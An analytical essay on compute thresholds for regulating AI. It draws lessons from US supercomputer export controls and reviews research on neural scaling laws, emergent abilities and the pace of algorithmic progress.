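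The parts for a cluster were easy to get. Johnson told the Senate that American companies could export processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS directly to civilian buyers in China and Russia. Twenty such processors add up to 70,000 MTOPS on paper, though a real cluster would need more to reach that performance because it loses time distributing tasks and exchanging results. Livermore estimated that linking computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and the necessary software was widely available. Under Grosch's law, replacing one large machine with many small ones would have been much more expensive, but by 2000 that extra cost had largely disappeared.

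Livermore estimated that clusters achieved at most about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel machines. Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster is harder to operate than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand, although Livermore thought this was less of an obstacle in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. Some problems also cannot be divided among processors, and battlefield systems may need answers faster than a cluster can produce them. A limit on single machines could still work for such uses.

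Defense Department officials still disagreed about how much this mattered. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), officials in two of the department's offices believed that countries of concern could build clusters faster than 190,000 MTOPS, while officials in the department's intelligence agency and technology security administration believed that these countries still faced serious obstacles. A Defense study of October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of American stand-alone systems, and advised against using them as a reason to decontrol every class of fast computer.

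The government had ample warning by 1995. A classified 1994 study predicted that advances in computing would seriously weaken the controls by the turn of the century, and the Stanford team described clustering a year later. Changing the limit could not solve the problem. A limit of 70,000 MTOPS would have freed every individual computer up to that speed from the controls, while one low enough to prevent clustering would have had to cover the processors in ordinary personal computers, which ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in August 2000.

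GAO collected 12 ideas for fixing the limits, most of which did not address clusters. Counting processors would have been simpler than calculating MTOPS, but computer experts did not agree on what a processor was. The results of a standard performance test would have depended on the buyer's operating system, and some in the industry expected designers to find ways around any particular test. Another proposal would have tied the limit to a list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so that it rose as those computers got faster. Controls on networking equipment would have addressed clusters directly, but companies all over the world already made and sold it. GAO did not judge whether any of the ideas was feasible and asked Commerce to convene a panel of experts, which Commerce eventually did in 2004.

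### Market availability or military danger

The defence act for fiscal 1998 required the president to justify each increase in the limit to Congress by addressing whether other countries could supply computers between the old and new limits, what military uses computers at the new level could have, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO complained repeatedly that presidents dealt mainly with the first question.

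In August 2000 the president's report covered 22 military uses, although the 1998 study had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. When the limit rose to 85,000 MTOPS five months later, Westin pointed out that all but four of the 194 military uses in that study now fell below it. By January 2002, computers within the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The Defense officials who prepared the justification told GAO that the limit was "driven by the market" and by what the administration believed it could control.

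Even the evidence on the market was weak. Johnson noted that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the two terms used to justify the increases. The Stanford study had suggested that a computer model becomes hard to track somewhere between 200 and several thousand units, a range too wide to settle many cases. For the 2002 increase, the president's report named ten companies that would sell servers with 32 Itanium chips early that year. GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys was making one. The forecast had come from industry, and a coalition of American computer companies had asked for a higher limit in August 2001. Commerce did not carry out the formal study of foreign supply that its regulations provided for.

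Commerce replied to GAO in 1998 that the old policy was "a relic of the Cold War", that many military applications ran well on slow machines, and that owning a fast computer would not by itself improve a country's weapons industry. In 2002 it argued that the three points in the law left out clustering and the rapid improvement in mass-produced chips. It added that most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 33 countries coordinate such controls, wanted to stop controlling computers altogether. The State Department accepted that the 2002 justification had gaps but considered them irrelevant because countries could do nearly all the same work on clusters, though somewhat more slowly.

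McLoughlin and Fergusson summarise industry's broader argument that foreign companies would take any sales American companies had to refuse, and would spend the profits on research. A weaker American computer industry would, on this argument, eventually weaken the armed forces, which increasingly relied on commercial technology.

The figures only modestly support industry's argument. GAO found in 1998 that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market and that the main foreign competitors, in Japan, worked under similar export controls. McLoughlin and Fergusson estimate that China bought about 3% of American exports of computers and components in 2004. Clustering was the better reason for raising the limit, because it did not depend on foreign companies selling comparable machines.

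In 2000, GAO called the controls ineffective because of clusters. When it objected to a higher limit in 2002, Commerce quoted that finding against it. GAO replied that clustering loses speed and takes effort, and that countries able to buy the finished machine would avoid both drawbacks. On that view, the limit delayed countries' access to fast computers. Westin put the delay at nearly a year for the 2001 increase, because the new limit freed computers of 85,000 MTOPS from control almost a year before the Defense Department expected tier 3 countries to be able to build clusters that fast.

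When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a control level of 28,000, and some of them complained. The members agreed on the higher figure in December 2002. The United States brought its general control level into line a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

### From MTOPS to weighted teraflops

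By 2000 both government and industry experts considered MTOPS obsolete. Newer processors owed much of their performance to moving data quickly, which the rating left out, so two chips with the same clock speed could perform very differently. The rating also failed to separate vector computers from large servers full of mass-market chips, which could score as high. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. Companies such as Cray, NEC and Fujitsu built specialised machines around these processors, and industry experts put the market at about 300 a year. A Defense official told GAO that these were the computers to keep from countries of concern, because they could solve military problems that clusters could not.

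The unit stayed in use for years after the experts had abandoned it, partly because Congress had written MTOPS into the 1998 act. The president could raise the threshold by sending Congress a report, but the Commerce Department believed that replacing the unit required changing the statute. In January 2001 President Clinton proposed ending most controls on computer hardware, but kept them only because the act required it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions of the act.

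The Wassenaar members adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance, in December 2005, and the president reported the American change to Congress in February 2006. The measure counts only additions and multiplications of numbers of 64 bits or more. It gives the result in weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The weighting dealt with the difference in design by counting vector systems for more than others, so a specialised machine could now exceed the limit at a lower raw speed than a server built from ordinary chips.

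The president set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) compared the new limit with the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for countries of concern since the 2002 increase. Only one would still need a licence, so the change of unit also loosened the control considerably. The Defense Department answered that computers last only three to six years and that many of the 29 were already becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a computer too old for the American government could still be useful to another country's military.

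GAO also could not work out why the government had chosen 0.75 over the other levels it considered, because officials had kept no record of the steps. They had relied partly on the list of the 500 fastest computers, whose entries come from the machines' owners and makers. The law required the president to assess military uses, but the Defense Department now said that there were too many and that they changed too fast for a complete analysis. GAO replied that the president's report to Congress did not mention this difficulty, and that the agencies gave no indication that they had asked for relief from the requirement.

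The new unit did not solve the problem of clusters, which made up 360 of the 500 fastest computers in November 2005. Regulators largely stopped trying to control the computing power that clusters could already provide and focused on expensive machines that few companies could build. The Defense Department said export controls could only limit access to "the most efficient and reliable computers".

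American export rules for AI chips ran into a similar difficulty two decades after GAO's report on clusters. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and interconnect, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Commerce aimed the interconnect limit, 600 gigabytes a second, at the large clusters that train AI models. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and so needed no licence. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the interconnect criterion and relied on calculating performance, both in total and relative to the chip's area.

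### Where the analogy with AI fails

The export rules limited machines, whereas AI thresholds apply to models. A computer's rating measures the work it can do in the future, and each additional machine has to be built and shipped. Training compute measures work already done. Anyone who obtains a copy of the trained model has its abilities without repeating that work, so a rule that applies only when the model crosses a border may come too late. Export limits restricted who could buy a product, while AI thresholds place duties on the developer, whoever the customers are.

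The growing availability of fast computers was a fair reason to raise the export limit, even if presidents often overstated how available they were, because refusing to sell China a computer that it could build from parts achieved little. Wider availability is a much weaker reason to raise an AI threshold meant to catch dangerous models.

Every change to the main export limit was an increase, although in 1999 the Cox Committee, a House committee on technology transfers to China, recommended lowering the level for that country if it refused inspections. Better software might have justified a reduction, since it lets the same computer do more, but a limit based on what the market sold could not account for this. An AI threshold meant to catch models with a given ability would have to come down as methods improve.

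## The neural scaling law of 2020 and its correction in 2022

The officials who set the export limits had no formula connecting a computer's speed to what its buyer could do with it. For language models, researchers have had part of such a formula since January 2020, when OpenAI published its scaling law. Developers planned the largest models of the next two years around it. Error does fall predictably as compute grows, but in March 2022 DeepMind showed that OpenAI had misjudged the best way to divide compute between a larger model and more text. Developers had therefore used their compute inefficiently.

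### What OpenAI measured

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. With the compute well spent,

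L ∝ C^−0.05

Multiplying compute by ten cuts the loss by 11% (a factor of 10^−0.05, or 0.89). Similar laws held for the number of parameters and the amount of data, as long as nothing else limited the model's performance. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since models of the same size had nearly the same loss even when their ratios of width to depth differed by a factor of 40. This finding makes compute attractive to a regulator, who would not need to know much about a model's design.

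Because C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget (C) must choose between more parameters (N) and more tokens (D). Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on slightly fewer tokens.

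Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending, but they calculated that it eventually must. Under their recipe, data grows so slowly with compute that the lowest loss it allows falls only as about C^−0.03. The compute law predicts a faster fall, C^−0.05, so at some point it predicts a lower loss than the data allows. The researchers estimated that this happens at roughly 10^4 petaflop-days (8.6 × 10^23 FLOP) and warned that the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. Even the top of that range is below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

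### DeepMind's three methods

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given compute budget.

1. Training curves. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded how the loss fell. For each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss at that point and noted its size. The best size grew as C^0.50.
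2. Fixed budgets. They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and spent each one on models of many sizes. Small models had too few parameters and large ones saw too little text, so the loss formed a valley. The bottom of the valley moved as C^0.49.
3. A formula. They fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even with a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is that from training on limited text. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The fitted values gave an exponent of 0.46.

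All three exponents are close to one half, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters on about 3.2 times as many tokens. The first two methods also implied about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Gopher was trained on 1.1.

### Two models with similar compute

For Gopher's budget, the three methods recommended a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained one with 70 billion, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published formula was

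L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

and the table applies it to both models. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench is a collection of varied tasks, of which DeepMind used 62.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Error no model can remove | 1.69 | 1.69 |
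| Error from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Error from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench score | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss slightly, but the extra text lowers it by much more. Its loss is less than 3% below its predecessor's, yet its test scores are 7.6 and 10.7 percentage points higher. In a forecasting exercise, 73 people had predicted on average that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla beat that score more than a year early, with about the same compute as its predecessor.

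The improvement was uneven. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics, where its score fell from 37% to 32%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the two models tied at 81.8%. The comparison is also imperfect because DeepMind had changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the mix of training text. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so it was more likely to have seen some of the test material. These were also the only two comparable runs at that scale. Still, the prediction held even though Chinchilla used almost 200 times the largest compute budget in DeepMind's second method.

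The formula also implies that a developer using the older approach, with Gopher's ratio of text to parameters, would need about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP to reach Chinchilla's predicted loss, or 3.6 times Chinchilla's compute.

### Why the first law was wrong

The way OpenAI counted parameters partly explains why its 2020 scaling law needed correction. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers, out of the parameter count N because the trends looked cleaner without them. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they make up half of the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, and many of OpenAI's models were smaller than 100 million parameters.

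In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) tested whether OpenAI's exclusion of embedding parameters from its counts could explain the disagreement. They used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models in OpenAI's range of sizes and counted parameters OpenAI's way. The exponent came out at 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73, although the formula's own exponent is about one half. They then trained five very small models and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

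In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues approximated OpenAI's set-up with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one feature at a time. They carried out more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. Three of the corrections concern the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run (the warm-up) and lower it towards the end (the decay).

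| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the decay to the length of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser to each model's size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting point is above 0.73 because OpenAI's raw figure was 0.88, before an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text a model processes in each step. OpenAI's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Some small models reached their optimal number of training tokens before the warm-up ended, so they appeared to need more text than they did. Larger models did not have this problem, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly.

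Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attributed OpenAI's exponent to learning-rate decay, because OpenAI had used a single long schedule for runs that ended at very different points. Their explanation was wrong, although their own exponent was right. Matching the decay to each run moved OpenAI's exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the last row of the table matches DeepMind's result without any decay.

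OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training data was wrong from the start, unlike Dennard scaling, which was correct until transistors became too small for it. The rule looked right because OpenAI had tested it on small models, the only ones anyone could afford to train in large numbers. It went uncorrected for 26 months, until a rival laboratory paid to test it on larger ones.

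### Errors in the correction

The 2022 formula had faults of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Their refit gave

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

DeepMind had rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. Its fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. That mistake produced an implausibly narrow range for the growth exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

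DeepMind's version of the formula gives about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which conflicts with the other two methods and with the model DeepMind built. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with them. It predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap half as large as in DeepMind's version. A model with Gopher's ratio of tokens to parameters would need about twice Chinchilla's compute to match its loss, down from 3.6 times under DeepMind's version.

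The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter has held up well in later checks. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes DeepMind reported differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by its description of the networks. The best ratio stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used. But the ratio depends on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a 2024 study by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality text.

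Researchers are also still revising the form of the equation. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the OpenAI and DeepMind formulas. On one large set of runs, the combined formula reduced the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds compared with DeepMind's, but it did little better on the most distant predictions. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests how well formulas fitted to runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters predict runs with other ratios. On average, OpenAI's form explained 50% of the variation in loss and DeepMind's explained 78%.

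None of these revisions has overturned the finding that loss falls smoothly as compute rises. The predicted rate of the fall has changed, however, because DeepMind's law includes a floor below which loss cannot go and OpenAI's did not. OpenAI's law predicts that going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP lowers loss by 11%. The refitted version of DeepMind's formula, with 20 tokens per parameter, predicts a fall from about 1.91 to 1.88, which is less than 2%. Both predictions extrapolate far beyond the training runs used to fit them. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the same tenfold increase in compute more than doubles the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, so a very small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability.

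### Sudden jumps in ability

Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". In 2022 Wei and colleagues called such changes emergent abilities. They found that on some tasks, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and then performance rises sharply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, tests on models just below a threshold may give no indication of what models just above it can do.

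Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests, an argument that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) calls the "mirage" hypothesis. Suppose a task needs a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Scores therefore leap if the test gives credit only for complete answers, even though they would rise steadily if it gave credit for each digit.

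*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests this explanation on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam benchmark. The researchers replaced the count of right answers with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct answer and the squared error of its probabilities. Performance on both measures still began to improve only after loss fell below a certain level. The researchers proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes from later work that a careful choice of measure removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

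*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing smoothly. The answer matters to forecasters because they can use a smooth measure to anticipate a jump. The all-or-nothing score is often more relevant to regulators, since a cyberattack that fails at its last step does no damage. The argument that emergence is a mirage created by coarse measures is therefore a good reason to track partial progress on dangerous tasks in models below a threshold, but it doesn't show that the danger itself grows gradually.

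### How often task performance is predictable

Lourie, Hu and Cho found a smooth and predictable trend on only 39% of the 46 ordinary tasks they re-examined. They also showed that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models. One of their examples uses CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. With loss measured on web text from a collection called C4, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to become good at CoQA at a higher loss than models trained on C4. With loss measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed to become good at it at a higher loss than the RedPajama models. They caution that all their cases come from two research projects, and that better techniques may yet make the trends reliable.

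The best evidence on the other side comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and predicted test accuracy Q directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

The researchers carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested the models on 12 benchmarks. To check the formula, they fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. The error was half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Predicting loss first and then using it to predict accuracy worked less well because the errors of the two steps add up.

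Much of the disagreement with Lourie and colleagues comes from the experimental conditions. For this test, the Apple researchers used one design, one mixture of data and a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. They also excluded from the fit any result less than 5 points above chance, which is where a sudden jump would begin. A developer can meet those conditions when planning its next model, but a regulator comparing models from different companies cannot. The largest models in the study were also trained with only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/250 of the European threshold.

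OpenAI has forecast over a longer range, according to Krajewski and colleagues. It used models with a thousandth of the compute to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, though success on individual problems did not always rise with scale. Newer methods do not use a simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict how scores will develop during training, and across 66 tasks it did 44% better than standard curves. Such a tool may help a developer decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities, but it does not give a legislature a fixed relation from which to derive a compute threshold.

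### What one compute figure covers

Gopher and Chinchilla were dense models of the same general design from the same company, and a compute threshold would have treated them almost identically. Much of the difference in their performance came from the ratio of training tokens to parameters alone, and developers still choose that ratio for reasons unrelated to loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may train a smaller model for longer because smaller models are cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter.

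In a more extreme case, a model with 91 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, or 200 per parameter, uses 10^25 FLOP. According to the refitted formula, a developer could reach the same loss with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by training a model with about 224 billion parameters at the 20-to-1 ratio. The European threshold would separate these two models even though they predict text equally well, and the one below it would cost roughly two and a half times as much to run. This is an extrapolation, but a developer could clearly stay under a threshold by training a larger model on fewer tokens, with little loss of ability.

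Data and post-training widen the range further. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 newly tested ones on six benchmarks. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a ceiling, defined as the score that only 2% of models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling was 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test. Many models with the same compute scored far lower. Before post-training, larger models often scored below smaller ones, but the ceiling after post-training rose consistently with compute.

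Compute can still serve as the first filter that Heim and Koessler proposed because the ceiling on capability rises with compute, even though individual models vary widely. At any given time, a threshold will miss few models with abilities that normally require more compute, but it will capture many unremarkable ones. A regulator can correct this over-inclusion by testing the models above the threshold and exempting the harmless ones.

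How long this remains true depends on the ability being measured. Zhang and colleagues fitted their ceilings to the models of one period and checked them against those of the next. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. In mathematics, the ceiling kept rising at the same level of compute. Over the periods they compared, from mid-2022 to March 2025, a threshold based on knowledge could have stayed unchanged, but one based on mathematical reasoning would have needed lowering.

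## Algorithmic progress: the same capability for less compute

The faster algorithms improve, the further a threshold has to come down. Researchers usually express the pace of improvement as a halving time, the time it takes for the training compute needed for a given result to fall by half. Estimates published since 2024 range from two months to almost a year. A threshold would be ten times too high for its original purpose after seven months on the fastest estimate, and after about three years on the slowest.

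### How researchers estimate the rate

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and record each year the least training compute any model has used to reach it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review from a research group that tracks AI trends, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It requires few assumptions, but not many models reach any given level and developers often keep their training compute secret, so a single pair of models can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from this pair alone would imply that the compute requirement falls by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

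A statistical model can draw on many more systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published or newly measured scores for predicting the same few collections of text. They took DeepMind's formula for loss and let each parameter and each training token count for more as methods improved:

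L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀)), D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a base year, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. The formula has no term for the error that no model can remove, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years. For example, if better methods doubled the value of a parameter every 20 months and the value of a token every 14 months, the compute needed would halve every 8.2 months.

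The fitted halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best gave a median of 7.8 months and an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Extrapolation from 2014 to 2023 put the gain from better methods at the equivalent of about 22,000 times more compute, although no model in the data showed a gain that large. Over the same years, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold and contributed more to performance than better methods did.

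That growth weakens the estimate because newer models had better methods and more compute at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The formula also treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given date, which is false. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the rate up to nine times slower than Ho and colleagues found.

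### Gains that depend on scale

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can change the method and hold everything else fixed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, but multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for three things they did not test (mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text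 into tokens) brought the total to only about 76 times.

Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they trained larger models. The transformer's loss fell faster with compute than the LSTM's, so its advantage widened from about 8-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. They extrapolated the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the trend in training compute for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. The combined gain since 2012 was 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, so the compute needed for the same capability halved about every 11 months. The first two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

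The 2023 figure is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figure lies five orders of magnitude beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in each direction and still attributed most of the gain to the same two changes, so that attribution is more secure than the estimate of the total gain.

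If they are right, much of what earlier researchers measured was not a steady flow of inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers compare each year's models with a method that predates the transformer, see the gap widen as training runs grow, and mistake the widening for further discoveries.

Gundlach and colleagues describe algorithmic progress as "punctuated", with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. Adopting the transformer, for example, reduced the compute needed for a given capability once, and training larger transformers afterwards did not reduce it again. A threshold set soon after such a change might therefore correspond to roughly the same capability for years, then quickly stop doing so when the next change arrives. Heim and Koessler instead expected the link between compute and risk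 to weaken gradually.

The measured rate also depends on the reference method, a seemingly technical choice that any calculation of effective compute requires. Mixture-of-experts transformers trained on growing budgets improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress relative to those is zero.

### Faster estimates from recent models

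Studies of newer models mostly give higher rates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on a general index of model ability. For each score, it estimates how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell. The weighted average was a 60-fold fall per year, but the weights were subjective and the median was 16-fold.

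Anson Ho, who helped lead the 2024 study, has also moved to a higher figure. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho guessed that required compute falls about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. This is a personal estimate, not Epoch AI's official position. Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, included no newer estimate by late November 2026. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, quotes a guess of about 4-fold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

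| Estimate | Fall in required compute per year | Halving time | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 27 months |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4-fold | 6 months | 20 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, major developers | 7-fold | 4 months | 14 months |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months |
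| MIRI, recent models | 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months |

The first two rows cover only loss after the first training stage. The others rely at least partly on test scores or general judgment, so they capture some of the gains from post-training. They may also include gains that appear only on the tests, because developers can train models to do well on popular benchmarks.

Ho finds the higher rate hard to explain by algorithms alone. Progress of 10-fold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho attributes much of the difference to data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do, and the largest companies spend billions of dollars on it. Better data would also explain why models kept improving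 during 2025, when training compute grew little.

The "densing law", which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024, describes a related trend in the number of parameters needed for a given capability. A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match it, divided by the number it has. Among open models, the highest density doubled roughly every three months. That is shorter than most of the halving times in the table, but it doesn't measure the fall in training compute, because developers also changed how much text they trained on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in such models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. A model that matches an older one with half the parameters may therefore have taken much more than half the compute to train.

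### How long until a threshold is ten times too high?

If a threshold of C* matches a certain capability today and the halving time is h months, then after t months the same capability requires

C* × 2^(−t/h)

A tenfold fall in the compute needed for the same capability takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, halvings. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of roughly 8 months, with an interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold fall would take about 27 months, with a range of about 17 to 46 months.

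At the central rate, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today, the American threshold, would require 10^25, the European threshold, in 27 months. In four and a half years it would require 10^24, well below both thresholds.

The calculation assumes that C* was right to begin with, that every developer adopts better methods at once, and that progress is equally fast at all scales and for all abilities. Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict the assumption about scale. They estimate that a decade of better methods may have produced only about a 20-fold efficiency gain at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give. The assumption about abilities is doubtful too, since Zhang and colleagues found faster progress in mathematics than on a test of knowledge. Ho and colleagues measured progress in text prediction, and nobody has established a halving time for abilities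 such as designing a pathogen.

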